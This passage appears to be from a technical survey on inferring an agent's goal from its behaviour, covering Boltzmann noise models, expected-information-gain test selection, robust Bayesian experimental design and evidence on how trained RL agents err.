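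To separate the two uses of β, Ghosal and colleagues compared four observers. Each used either the correct β or a default to choose requests, and either the correct β or the default to interpret the answers. They did this for three combinations of true and assumed values:

| Most reliable feedback | Default β compared with the true values | Where the correct β mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (true β of 10, against 0.1 for demonstrations) | Too low for comparisons, too high for demonstrations | Mainly in choosing |
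| Demonstrations (true β of 1, against 0.5 for comparisons) | Too high for everything | Mainly in interpreting |
| Comparisons | Too high for everything | In both |

In the first case, an observer with the correct β values asked for comparisons. Interpreting the answers with the default β then did little harm, because the default was too low for comparisons. In the second case, the observer correctly asked mostly for demonstrations even with the wrong β, but then treated the answers as more reliable than they were. No general rule about which kind of feedback to start with would have worked in all three cases.

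Ghosal and colleagues then had seven volunteers give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. Volunteers steered a dot with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the dot kept sliding in its last direction whenever they pressed nothing. The comparisons had no time limit. For each reward, the researchers fitted β to the person's answers about the other four and compared the result with a default of 1.

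Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the observer also chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). That fits the idea that a wrong β harms both the choice of feedback and the inference from it. But the evidence is weaker than the last p-value makes it look, because the 35 trials came from only seven people and the researchers had designed the task so that one kind of feedback would be much noisier than the other.

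The noise model can also be more detailed than one β for each kind of feedback. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a robot give each feature its own β in each question, based on which features it predicts the person will attend to. The robot then tends to choose pairs of trajectories that differ in the features it is trying to learn about. If the person attends to something else, the robot has asked a poor question and also misreads the answer.

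### When a careless agent reveals more

A higher β always makes tests A and B more informative, but this changes when both candidate goals favor the same turn. In the earlier example, the coin and a gem both lie to the robot's left, so the coin goal favors left by 1 unit and the gem goal by 2. This test provides 0.002 bits at β = 0.2, 0.026 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 5. It is less informative at β = 5 than at β = 1 because an agent's mistakes can reveal how much it values something, and a very careful robot makes almost none under either goal.

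In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found this effect in a setting where the observer chooses which teacher to ask. Each teacher compares two items and has a known β. Asking a less rational teacher was often more informative, because the teacher's occasional mistakes show that two items are close in value.

A related result appears in work by Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, who choose questions and teachers together. Their method picks the pair that most reduces the volume of the confidence region around the estimated reward. The information in one answer is proportional to

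β² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the teacher picks the better option. Raising β increases the first factor but brings p closer to 1, which shrinks the last. When the options differ by 1 unit, the product peaks at a β of about 2.4, where the teacher is right 92 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational teacher isn't necessarily the most informative one.

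An observer who wants to know which option an agent prefers should therefore study careful agents, though careless ones may be better for learning how strong the preference is. A careless agent is useful only if the observer knows its β.

### How well active selection holds up

Flips like the one between tests A and B could make active selection useless in practice, since nobody knows β exactly. Liu and colleagues tested this in simulations with 20 teachers and 10,000 candidate questions. With the correct β for every teacher, their method reached an estimation error of 1.25 after 1,000 answers, compared with 3.30 when they picked questions and teachers at random. To test the effect of wrong β values, they added a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3 to each true value, which lay between 0 and 2, before choosing questions and teachers. The quality of the final policy remained stable despite these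 errors.

This is encouraging, but the test was mild. The researchers changed β only for choosing questions, not for interpreting answers, which is where overestimates do the most harm in the maze. They also tested only overestimates, so the simulations don't show what happens when β is too low. Many of the 10,000 candidate questions were probably almost as good as the best one, so a wrong ranking would have had little effect. Errors matter more when an observer can run only a few tests.

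The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) studied how well actively selecting questions works for learning people's moral preferences, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each simulated person scored abstract cases by a weighted sum of their features and chose between pairs of them. They compared random questions with questions chosen to maximize information gain, under two kinds of noise.

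Under *response noise*, the person calculates both scores correctly, but a random error then affects the choice. Mistakes are more common when the scores are close, much as in the Boltzmann model. Actively chosen questions gave better predictions than random ones even when this noise was strong. Under *preference noise*, the person draws slightly different weights for every question. Here, actively chosen questions did about as well as random ones at almost every noise level.

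One reason for the difference may be mathematical. When the weights vary, the noise in a comparison grows with how much the two cases differ in their features. The answer can therefore still be unreliable when two very different cases have very different average scores. A selection rule that depends on large differences to produce reliable answers then loses its advantage.

Active selection did worst when a person's preferences changed partway through. With five features, it usually recovered and overtook random selection within 10 to 20 further questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, it did no better than random selection for the rest of the 50 questions, and sometimes did worse. Active selection chose each new question using earlier answers, which described preferences the person no longer had. The same problem could arise if the maze robot were still learning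 while the observer tested it.

Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who followed if-then rules while the observer assumed a weighted sum. Active selection then had little or no advantage. In a simulated task where a robot adjusts to a person's preferences, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that a linear model of those preferences stopped improving before the error fell to 10 percent, however well the robot chose its questions. A more flexible model kept improving. Noise increased both the number of questions needed and the advantage of active over random selection. This agrees with the response-noise result that a noisy agent makes the choice of test more important if the observer assumes the right form of noise.

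In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result. They trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters on judgments about which of two answers was better, choosing the pairs either at random or by a measure of uncertainty. Selecting by uncertainty brought no consistent improvement, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. However, the experiment concerned training a model, not inferring a goal, and it did not use EIG. The selection rule first picked prompts on which the model's answers were most unpredictable, then pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. It did not subtract the unpredictability that would remain if the reward were known, as EIG does.

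### Rules that reward useless tests

*Volume removal*, a popular rule for choosing questions, shows how badly a plausible score can go wrong. It favors the question whose answer should eliminate the largest share of the observer's current beliefs. If P(q) is the probability of answer q, averaged over the candidate goals, the score works out as

1 − Σ_q P(q)²

With two possible answers, the score reaches its maximum of ½ whenever both are equally likely on average. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) points out that a question with two identical options always meets this condition, because the person picks each option half the time, whatever they want. Such a question gets the maximum score even though its answer teaches the observer nothing. EIG gives it zero, the lowest possible score.

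An equivalent test in the maze puts the coin and the exit together, directly opposite the robot. Both turns are then equally good under both goals, so the test reveals nothing, but volume removal gives it the maximum score of ½. Test A gets the same score at every β, because its two predictions always average one half. Test B scores 0.48 at β = 0.2 and 0.375 at β = 5. Volume removal therefore always ranks test A above test B, even when test B is four times as informative.

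The rule had nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search procedures, which tended to settle on other questions before finding the useless ones. The questions could still be hard to answer. To learn how fast a person would like it to move, between 0 and 10 meters per second, a robot using volume removal would ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. In user studies with 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot, participants found questions chosen by EIG easier to answer. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions.

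Choosing questions by EIG avoids hard ones only if the observer assumes a realistic amount of noise. An observer who assumes perfect optimality expects the person to answer the question about 4.9 and 5.1 without error, so the question's EIG is a full bit, the maximum for a question with two answers. Under the same assumption, test A would still have an EIG of one bit if the left-hand route were only a millimeter shorter to the coin and the right-hand route only a millimeter shorter to the exit. Overestimating β therefore brings back the near-identical options that EIG was supposed to exclude. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their model of the person limits their approach.

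Choosing tests by EIG can also waste some of them, even when β is right. At β = 5, two runs of test A score 0.94 bits each, although there is only 1 bit to learn. An observer who plans several tests in advance by picking the highest scores will therefore get near-copies of the same test. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) addresses this problem by also requiring the questions in a batch to differ from one another. At β = 0.2, however, each run reveals so little that the observer needs to repeat tests.

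EIG also wastes questions because it treats all uncertainty about the reward as equally important. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, note that many different rewards lead to the same behavior, and that EIG will use questions to tell them apart. Their method instead scores a question by how closely the rewards that remain plausible after the answer agree on something the designer cares about, such as how they rank trajectories. This suits a designer who wants a robot to behave well and can ignore differences that never affect its behavior. But someone who wants to know an agent's goal may care about a difference that has no effect in the present maze and would have one in another.

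### A robot that repeats its last move

Suppose the observer doesn't know β and looks for a test that works at any value. In test C, the ring is 22 meters around, the coin is 1 meter to the left, and the exit is 1 meter to the right. Going left is 20 units better for the coin goal, and going right is 20 units better for the exit goal. The test gives 0.87 bits at β = 0.2 and almost exactly 1 bit at β = 1 and β = 5. It beats tests A and B at all three values, so an observer who averages over them will choose it.

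Suppose the robot repeats its last turn out of habit, whatever its goal, and has to turn left to reach the junction. It then turns left again whether it wants the coin or the exit, so test C provides no evidence about its goal. But the observer takes the turn as evidence favoring the coin, by 55 to 1 if the assumed β is 0.2 and by 485 million to 1 if it is 1.

Repeating the test makes the observer's mistake worse. If the robot always approaches the junction in the same way, it turns left every time, and the observer takes this for a strong and consistent preference. In earlier examples, the observer could tell from a low estimate of β that the model was missing something. Here the robot never seems to make a mistake, so the estimate of β is high and doesn't reveal the problem.

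No value of β can represent the habit, because β only determines how strongly the robot responds to differences in value, and the habit does not depend on them. A weaker habit makes Test C nearly as uninformative. If the robot repeats its last turn in 90 percent of runs and otherwise heads straight for its target, it turns left every time if it wants the coin and 90 percent of the time if it wants the exit. The test then provides an average of 0.05 bits instead of 1, and a left turn favors the coin by only 1.1 to 1.

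Trained robots do make errors of this kind. *Workspace Models* (2026) describes "copycat behavior", in which robots that learn by imitation and can see their own history copy their previous actions. In *BPP* (2026), a robot that handled marshmallows sometimes made the motion of dropping them with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp them again after it had already succeeded. It was replaying sequences from its training demonstrations regardless of what it saw. The sliding dot in the study by Ghosal and colleagues had a similar effect on human data. When a volunteer hesitated, the dot moved on, and an observer who treats every step as a choice would conclude that the volunteer liked the tiles ahead.

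An observer whose behavioral model included the robot's last turn could have calculated in advance that test C would provide no information. Expected information gain (EIG) is calculated the same way whether or not the model includes that turn, but it accounts only for errors that are in the model.

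## Choosing tests that survive a wrong noise model

An observer who doesn't know β can still choose between tests A and B, but has to decide what counts as a good choice. Suppose the robot's β is either 0.2 or 5, with equal probability. Test B has the higher expected information gain (EIG) if β is 0.2, and test A does if β is 5.

### Averaging over β or preparing for the worst

One remedy is to average the predictions for each goal over the possible values of β and calculate the EIG from the averages. In test A, the average probability of a left turn is 0.77 if the agent wants the coin and 0.23 if it wants the exit. In test B, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.50. The EIG is 0.22 bits for test A and 0.10 bits for test B, so the observer runs test A.

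A more cautious observer calculates the EIG separately for each β and picks the test with the higher minimum. Both minimums occur at a β of 0.2, where the EIG is 0.007 bits for test A and 0.027 bits for test B, so this observer runs test B.

The second calculation assumes that the observer will know β when interpreting the result. An observer who has only the averaged predictions can do worse. The table shows how much one run changes, on average, the base-2 logarithm of the probability that this observer assigns to the true goal.

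| True β | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.008 |
| 5 | +0.61 | +0.21 |

If the robot is careless, the observer is on average better off not running test A. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2023) calls this *negative interference*, where an unknown that the observer isn't trying to learn, here β, causes the data to push beliefs away from the truth.

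Which test is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how many runs the observer sees. Suppose the observer names the likelier goal after one run. With test A, the observer is wrong 45 percent of the time for a careless robot and 0.7 percent for a careful one. With test B, the figures are 40 and 25 percent. Test B is therefore better only if a mistake about a careless robot is more than about five times as harmful as a mistake about a careful one. If the observer instead has 100 runs and must keep the risk of error below about 5 percent whatever β is, only test B is suitable, because it needs about 70 runs in the worse case and test A needs about 270.

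### An adversary with a limited budget

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the worst case as a game. The observer chooses a test, and an adversary called "nature" then replaces the assumed distribution of goals and outcomes with the one that leaves the least to learn. With no restrictions, nature would make behavior independent of the goal, and every test would be worthless. A budget therefore limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between nature's distribution and the assumed one. The paper proves that the observer should then score each test by

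I_α = α/(α − 1) × log Σ_x [ Σ_R P(R) P(x | R)^α ]^(1/α)

where x runs over the possible outcomes and R over the candidate goals. This quantity is *Sibson's mutual information*. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the budget grows. As α approaches 1, the score becomes the ordinary EIG, and as α approaches 0, every test scores zero. Just below 1, the score is roughly the EIG minus a penalty for tests whose information varies a lot from run to run.

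The game also determines how the observer should update on the result. The observer multiplies the prior by P(x | R)^α instead of P(x | R), which raises every likelihood ratio to the power α. At an assumed β of 5, one wrong turn in test B normally favors the exit by 240 million to 1. With α = 0.2, the same turn favors the exit by 48 to 1.

In test A, nature's best move is to make the robot more careless. If the observer assumes a β of 5 and sets α to 0.04, nature makes the robot behave as if its β were 0.2. In test B, nature can do its damage with a smaller change to the robot's behavior, because the exit goal favors neither turn there. Nature can make a robot that wants the exit go left almost every time, as a robot that wants the coin would. A KL budget of 0.35 makes test B worthless, whereas test A stays useful at budgets of up to 1.81. An observer who assumes a β of 5 and uses this method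 will therefore choose test A.

This choice is the opposite of the earlier worst-case choice because the earlier calculation allowed only for a different β. This one also allows for the robot having a habit of turning left, which would decide its turn whenever its goal leaves it indifferent.

With two goals and two turns, the observer can calculate the score exactly. In larger problems, the paper estimates it by simulating pairs of goals and outcomes. The estimates are noisy, so the test with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high. The paper's algorithm instead picks a test at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the estimated score. In a regression problem with ten unknowns, the tests it chose fell short of the best possible score by 0.018 on average, compared with 0.282 for a search that maximized the estimate.

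The paper also reports 10,000 simulated experiments in each of two smaller problems. In one, the experimenter fitted a straight line and assumed normal errors, but the true errors included more extreme values. In the other, the experimenter estimated success rates in two groups, and the counts varied more than the model allowed. The table gives the error of the final estimates.

| Problem | α | Random design | Design with the highest score |
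|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0.68 | 0.257 |
| Line | 0.056 | 0.46 | 0.247 |
| Two groups | 1 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| Two groups | 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.071 |

Choosing a good design mattered far more than lowering α for the line, but hardly helped for the two groups until α was low. Ordinary Bayesian updating was badly overconfident in both problems, and lowering α reduced the overconfidence. But robust designs can be strange. With α at 0.147 or below, the method put all 100 participants in one group, which reduced the average error but provided no data on the other group. According to the paper, worst-case designs can be too conservative, and nobody yet knows how to adjust α as data come in.

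### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, start from the update rule instead. They replace the likelihood with a loss ℓ(R, x), which measures how badly goal R accounts for outcome x:

P(R | x) = P(R) exp(−ω ℓ(R, x)) / m(x), where m(x) = Σ_R P(R) exp(−ω ℓ(R, x))

The learning rate ω controls how far the data move the observer's beliefs. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, multiplying it by ω is the same as raising the likelihood to the power ω, so ω plays the role of α in the maximin update.

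The score for a test, the *Gibbs expected information gain*, is the average KL divergence between this new posterior and the prior. The average weights each outcome in proportion to m(x) instead of its probability under the assumed model. The algorithm simulates outcomes from the assumed model, reweights them, runs the test with the highest score, updates and repeats.

The two methods share an update rule but can choose different tests. If the observer assumes a β of 5 and sets both exponents to 0.2, the scores in bits are:

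| Score | Test A | Test B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EIG | 0.94 | 0.31 | A |
| Maximin | 0.44 | 0.11 | A |
| Gibbs | 0.16 | 0.28 | B |

The difference comes from right turns in test B, which are strong evidence for the exit. Under the assumed model, they occur in 25 percent of runs. The Gibbs score gives them a weight of 32 percent, much as if the robot were more careless than assumed. Nature reduces them to 2 percent of runs.

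Barlas and colleagues tested their method on four simulated problems, one of which resembles goal inference. In that problem, the observer had ten questions to learn an agent's utility function, and the agent answered each by rating how much it preferred one basket of three goods to another. In one version, 40 percent of the answers were corrupted. In another, the answers were 4 or 10 times as noisy as the observer assumed, which is like overestimating β. The table shows the error in predicting the agent's answers, with ω = 0.6 wherever the observer used the new update.

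| Questions chosen by | Update | Correct model | Corrupted answers | Wrong noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EIG | Bayes | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Gibbs score | New | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Chance | New | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |
| Ordinary EIG | New | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |

The Gibbs method clearly helped only when answers were corrupted, and even then random questions did about as well. When the noise level was wrong, the case closest to a wrong β, the differences between methods were too small relative to sampling error to show that any was better.

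Choosing ω is also hard. In another of the problems, the observer had to use five blood samples, about half of them corrupted, to learn how a drug moves through the body. With a loss designed to discount outliers and ω = 0.2, the mismatch between predictions and reality fell from 0.52 under the standard method to 0.37. With ω = 0.6, it rose to 0.79. When the model was correct, the cautious setting raised the mismatch from 0.11 to 0.35. The outlier-discounting loss also requires continuous outcomes, so an observer couldn't use it on left and right turns.

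### Testing where predictions matter

An observer may care less about the tests themselves than about what the robot will do elsewhere. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyze how tests affect such predictions when the model is wrong. Let f* be the robot's true rate of left turns in some situation, f̄ the rate predicted by the best possible version of the observer's model, and f̂ the rate predicted by the version fitted to the data. Then

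(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

averaged over the situations that matter. No choice of tests can reduce the first term, which comes from the model itself. The second comes from fitting the model to limited data. The last is positive when the two errors point in the same direction, which Tang and colleagues call *error amplification*. Suppose the true rate is 0.95 and the best version of the model predicts 0.90. If the fitted version predicts 0.86, the squared error is 0.0081. If it predicts 0.94, it is just as far from the best version, but the squared error is only 0.0001.

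They also prove an error bound that grows when the tests differ from the situations that matter. For example, if a Boltzmann model is fitted to the mistakes that the robot with lapses in 5 percent of runs makes in test A, it predicts almost none in test B, as in the earlier comparison. Fitting the model to test B instead gives a β of 0.74, which predicts mistakes in 32 percent of runs of test A.

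The selection rule multiplies three factors. The first is the EIG. The second is higher if adding the test makes the whole set of tests more like the situations that matter. The third is higher if the fitted model disagrees on the test with a second model, which is trained on the same data with a penalty for agreeing with the fitted one. Nobody can observe f̄ or f* directly, so the rule uses this disagreement as a rough way to find tests where the two errors should offset each other.

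In three simulated problems with a wrong model, this rule gave the lowest prediction error. In two of them, its tests were less representative than any other method's, so the improvement there can't have come from representativeness. Tang and colleagues attribute it to the third factor. The rule did less well when Barlas and colleagues tried it on data with outliers. In their regression problem, it produced a mismatch of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for ordinary EIG.

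### What a trained agent would require

Nobody developed these three methods to infer an AI agent's goal. To use the maximin or Gibbs method, an observer would need a list of goals, the policy each one predicts, and a value for α or ω. The observer could choose the exponent by training several agents whose goals are in little doubt, then lowering the exponent until the observer's stated confidence matches how often the verdicts are right. This assumes that the new agent departs from the model about as much as those agents do.

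The method of Tang and colleagues needs a sample of the situations the agent will face, which someone looking for unexpected behavior in unfamiliar situations may not have. The method is also designed for accurate prediction, which doesn't require separating two goals that lead to the same behavior throughout the sample.

None of the three corrects an error that recurs in every run. In test C, the robot turned left out of habit, and at an assumed β of 1, each left turn favored the coin by 485 million to 1. With α = 0.2, each turn favors the coin by 55 to 1, but ten turns together still favor it by about 10¹⁷ to 1.

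### Repetition and control tests

An observer can catch some of these errors more simply by repeating a test to see how random the agent is. If β is either 0.2 or 5, ten runs of test A are almost enough to tell which. A careful robot (β = 5) makes at least nine of the ten turns in the same direction 99.8 percent of the time, while a careless one (β = 0.2) does so only 3 percent of the time. The observer can then stop if the robot is careful, or switch to test B if it isn't.

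A trained network that always picks its highest-scoring action will do the same thing in identical runs. To learn anything from repeating a test, the observer has to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the color of the walls. Repetition reveals randomness but not an error the robot makes every time, such as the habit in test C.

In a *control test*, every candidate goal predicts the same behavior. For example, the observer could put the coin and the exit together 5 meters to the robot's left on an 11-meter ring. Left is then better by 1 unit under either goal, so the observer can't learn which goal the robot has from the way it turns. But the robot should turn left in 99 percent of runs if β is 5, and in 55 percent if β is 0.2. If the two values are equally likely beforehand, one run gives 0.25 bits of information about β on average. Unlike calibration on a known reward, this doesn't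 require the observer to know which of the two goals the robot has.

The observer can vary the control to check other parts of the noise model. If both objects are on the right, a robot that turns left out of habit will still go left, which neither goal can explain at a high β. Putting both objects 4 meters to the left on a 12-meter ring raises the advantage of turning left to 4 units. A Boltzmann robot should then make far fewer mistakes than before, while a lapsing robot should make just as many.

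An observer who selects tests only by their expected information gain about the goal will never choose a control, because a control's expected gain is zero. The observer has to either add controls deliberately or also count information about the noise model.

These controls can also give false reassurance. The maze robot trained with the coin at the exit, so a control that puts the coin there resembles its training, and the robot may make fewer mistakes in it than when the coin and exit are apart. The control also assumes that the true goal is on the list of candidates. If the robot wants something else in the maze, its turns may look like carelessness or habit.

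### Reporting the verdict under several models

The observer can also infer the goal under several noise models and report every result. Suppose the robot turns left in 17 of 20 runs. The table shows the odds between the two goals if this happens in test A or in test B, assuming equal priors.

| Assumed model | 17 of 20 left in test A | 17 of 20 left in test B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Neither goal is possible | Exit is certain |
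| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 for the coin | 10²⁰ to 1 for the exit |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 1.2 million to 1 for the coin | 4.5 to 1 for the coin |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.2 | 16 to 1 for the coin | 57 to 1 for the coin |
| Lapse, ε = 0.1 | 8 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for the coin | 55 to 1 for the coin |

In test A, the evidence favors the coin under every model that allows mistakes, though its strength varies. In test B, the model also determines which goal the evidence favors. A careful robot that wants the coin would almost never make three wrong turns, but they would be unsurprising from a careless one. An observer who published only the result for β = 5 would report overwhelming evidence for the exit without showing that it depends entirely on that value.

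Agreement among the models is reassuring only if they don't share a mistake. None of these five includes a habit of turning left, so all of them would be wrong about a robot that had one. Adding a model that includes this habit would help, but each new model also makes disagreement more likely.

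## Do reinforcement-learning agents err as the models assume?

An observer with good evidence about how trained agents err could drop some of these noise models. The Boltzmann model has some theoretical support for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because the ideal solution of a common training method is a Boltzmann policy. But real networks may not reach that solution, and experiments so far only partly support the model.

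### What an entropy bonus predicts

An agent that settles too early on one way of acting may never discover a better one. To prevent this, developers often reward randomness during training. As in maximum causal entropy, they add a bonus for the entropy of the agent's choice, with a small weight of 1/β. For a single choice, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, show in effect that every policy π satisfies

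expected reward + (1/β) × entropy = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_β)

where π_β is the Boltzmann policy and Z is the sum in its denominator. The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only if π equals π_β. The Boltzmann policy is therefore the only one that maximizes the total. Over many steps the same argument holds with soft values in place of rewards.

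However, Schulman and colleagues point out that the usual bonus counts the randomness of the current choice but ignores how an action affects the agent's randomness later on. Under this bonus, the ideal policy applies the Boltzmann formula to ordinary expected rewards, allowing for the agent's own future mistakes. In the earlier example of the ledge and the courtyard, a robot trained with the full bonus takes the ledge in 40 percent of runs, compared with 73 percent for one trained with the usual bonus.

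The entropy weight also tends to be small. Brown and Young used 0.01 for their maze agents, which at face value means a β of 100. Their agents gained 1 unit for reaching the target and lost 0.1 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.95. A wrong step taken five steps from the target loses about 0.24 units, so the ideal policy would make that mistake about once in 20 billion moves. If a trained agent visibly errs, the errors probably have another cause, and the entropy argument gives no reason to expect them to follow the Boltzmann formula.

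### Where real networks fall short

Limited training is one possible cause of an agent's errors. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, the agent's reward estimates approach the true values only gradually. If developers stop training early, some error remains, and the network repeats it in every run.

A network also can't adjust its behavior in each situation separately, because the same weights produce all its choices. Schulman and colleagues note that Q-learning, a standard training method, estimates action values very inaccurately in practice. An agent that applies the Boltzmann formula to wrong values makes systematic errors. Suppose the maze robot wants the coin and has a β of 5, but its network overrates the right-hand corridor in test A by 2 units. It then turns right in 99 percent of runs.

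Strong networks make systematic errors too. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes chess positions in which Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, has trouble finding the winning move for reasons related to parity (whether some number is odd or even). A Boltzmann model with a β high enough to fit the program's usual play would assign almost no probability to missing a win.

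Unfamiliar situations can cause further errors. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) define an agent's error at each step as the value it loses by not taking the best action. They trained neural-network agents on two small grid games, Taxi and Cliff Walking, while replacing up to 70 percent of the agents' actions with random ones, then tested them without interference. The more actions they replaced, the more the agents' total error differed between training and testing.

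A β measured in training may therefore not apply elsewhere. But Qian and colleagues measured only the size of the losses, which isn't enough to distinguish the noise models. Distinguishing them would require grouping an agent's moves by how much it would lose from a mistake, then checking whether mistakes with larger losses are rarer, as the Boltzmann model predicts but the lapse model doesn't.

### Choices between colored shapes

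Brown and Young's experiment comes closest to a direct test of the Boltzmann model on trained networks. They trained 298 agents using convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, and PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each agent saw an 8-by-8 maze as an image and had to reach an object of a particular color and shape. Some agents had one target throughout, while others trained for 3 million steps on one target and then 3 million on another. Some training mazes contained a distractor object that brought no reward.

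Each test maze contained two of 24 possible objects, some with a color or shape that had never belonged to a target. Most of these pairs never occurred in training, so an agent's choices between them could have been inconsistent. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the log-odds of choosing one object over another equal the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the 276 pairs and used them to predict the rest. Among the held-out pairs where the agent reached one object at least 10 percentage points more often than the other, the scores correctly predicted which one in 89.73 percent of cases.

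The result is good evidence that the agents ranked the objects fairly consistently. It is weaker evidence for the Boltzmann formula, because any model in which agents usually choose the higher-ranked object makes the same prediction about which object they will choose more often. For example, if an agent chooses the coin over the gem in 60 percent of episodes and the model predicts 95 percent, the prediction still counts as correct.

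The predicted probabilities were less accurate. In the held-out pairs, they differed from the observed rates by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 21 points for a prediction of 50 percent every time. Brown and Young also compared how well several models predicted the rates of all three outcomes of an episode: reaching the first object, reaching the second, or reaching neither within 200 steps. The table shows the average KL divergence between observed and predicted rates, where lower is better. All rows but the first use the Boltzmann formula.

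| How the model sets the objects' values | Divergence |
|---|---|
| No values, equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 |
| Calculated from the agent's last target only | 0.204 |
| Calculated from the agent's whole training history | 0.151 |
| Fitted to each agent's choices, one value per color and shape | 0.125 |
| Fitted to each agent's choices, one value per object | 0.092 |

The last row shows the best fit that any Boltzmann model with a fixed value for each object can achieve, because the values were fitted to the same choices the model is tested on. That fit still leaves a quarter of the original divergence. With 100 episodes per pair, chance variation would account for only about 0.01, so the choices did depart from the Boltzmann formula.

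However, the departure may come from the mazes instead of the agents' errors. The distances to the two objects varied between episodes, and Brown and Young pooled all 100 episodes for each pair. Suppose an agent follows the Boltzmann formula exactly in every maze, and its scores favor the coin over the gem by 1 and the gem over a key by 2. The nearer object gets 2 extra points, and each object is nearer half the time. On average, the agent chooses the coin over the gem in 61 percent of episodes, the gem over the key in 74 percent and the coin over the key in 86 percent. The log-odds are 0.45, 1.05 and 1.83. If the scores didn't vary with distance, the first two would add up to the third, but here they add up to only 1.50.

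Brown and Young computed their scores from the agents' choices, not from a hypothesized goal. The second and third rows of the table are closer to goal inference. For these, Brown and Young simulated how training would change an agent's preference for each color and shape, using settings fitted across all the agents. The best-fitting weight for the simulation's entropy bonus was 0.70, far above the 0.01 used in the real training. The two weights aren't strictly comparable, since one applies to the outcome of an episode and the other to single moves, but the difference fits the idea that most of the randomness in the agents' choices didn't come from the bonus.

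Predictions based only on the last target were much worse than predictions based on the whole history, because early targets had lasting effects. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favored blue objects and diamonds. An observer who assumed the agent wanted only crosses would mistake these choices for noise and underestimate β.

The experiment also concerns choices between objects rather than individual moves. An agent could rank objects consistently and still take wrong turns in a pattern that no value of β describes. All the results come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze.

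### Scoring an agent against a goal

If the observer fits β separately for each candidate goal, the quality of each fit can measure how well that goal explains the agent's behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues call their version of this measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024).

An agent can pursue a goal skillfully or clumsily, so they compare it with policies at every level of competence. For each average reward that some policy could earn under the goal, they take the most random policy that earns exactly that much. In the decision problems considered here, these are the maximum causal entropy policies π_β, one for each β. The score measures how well the best of them predicts the agent's actions, compared with random guessing:

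MEG = max over β of E[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over the agent's own runs. The score is the average evidence, in natural logarithms, that a run provides for the best-fitting π_β over a policy that acts at random. In one of their examples, a mouse can move toward a piece of cheese or away from it. It scores 0.69 if it always moves toward the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80 percent of the time, and 0 if it moves at random.

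Rescaling the rewards leaves the score unchanged, because the fitted β adjusts. The fitted β can also be negative, so an agent that always does the worst thing for a goal scores as high as one that always does the best. In test A, the coin and exit goals favor opposite turns equally strongly, so every policy gets the same score for both. A robot that turns left in 73 percent of runs scores 0.11 for each goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative whenever the agent earns less than a random policy would.

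When the goal is unknown, the observer can search for the reward function with the highest score. The search has to exclude functions that reward whatever the agent does, since any agent that never varies its actions would get the maximum score under them.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to cross from one corner to another beside a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. The researchers calculated optimal policies and made some worse by adding random moves. These experiments therefore test the score, not how trained networks err.

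| Agent | Score for the true reward | Highest score found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of one square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of four squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Picks at random in 10 percent of moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Picks at random in 50 percent of moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |

The search can fail to find the best reward function, which is why the one it finds scores lower than the true reward in the first row.

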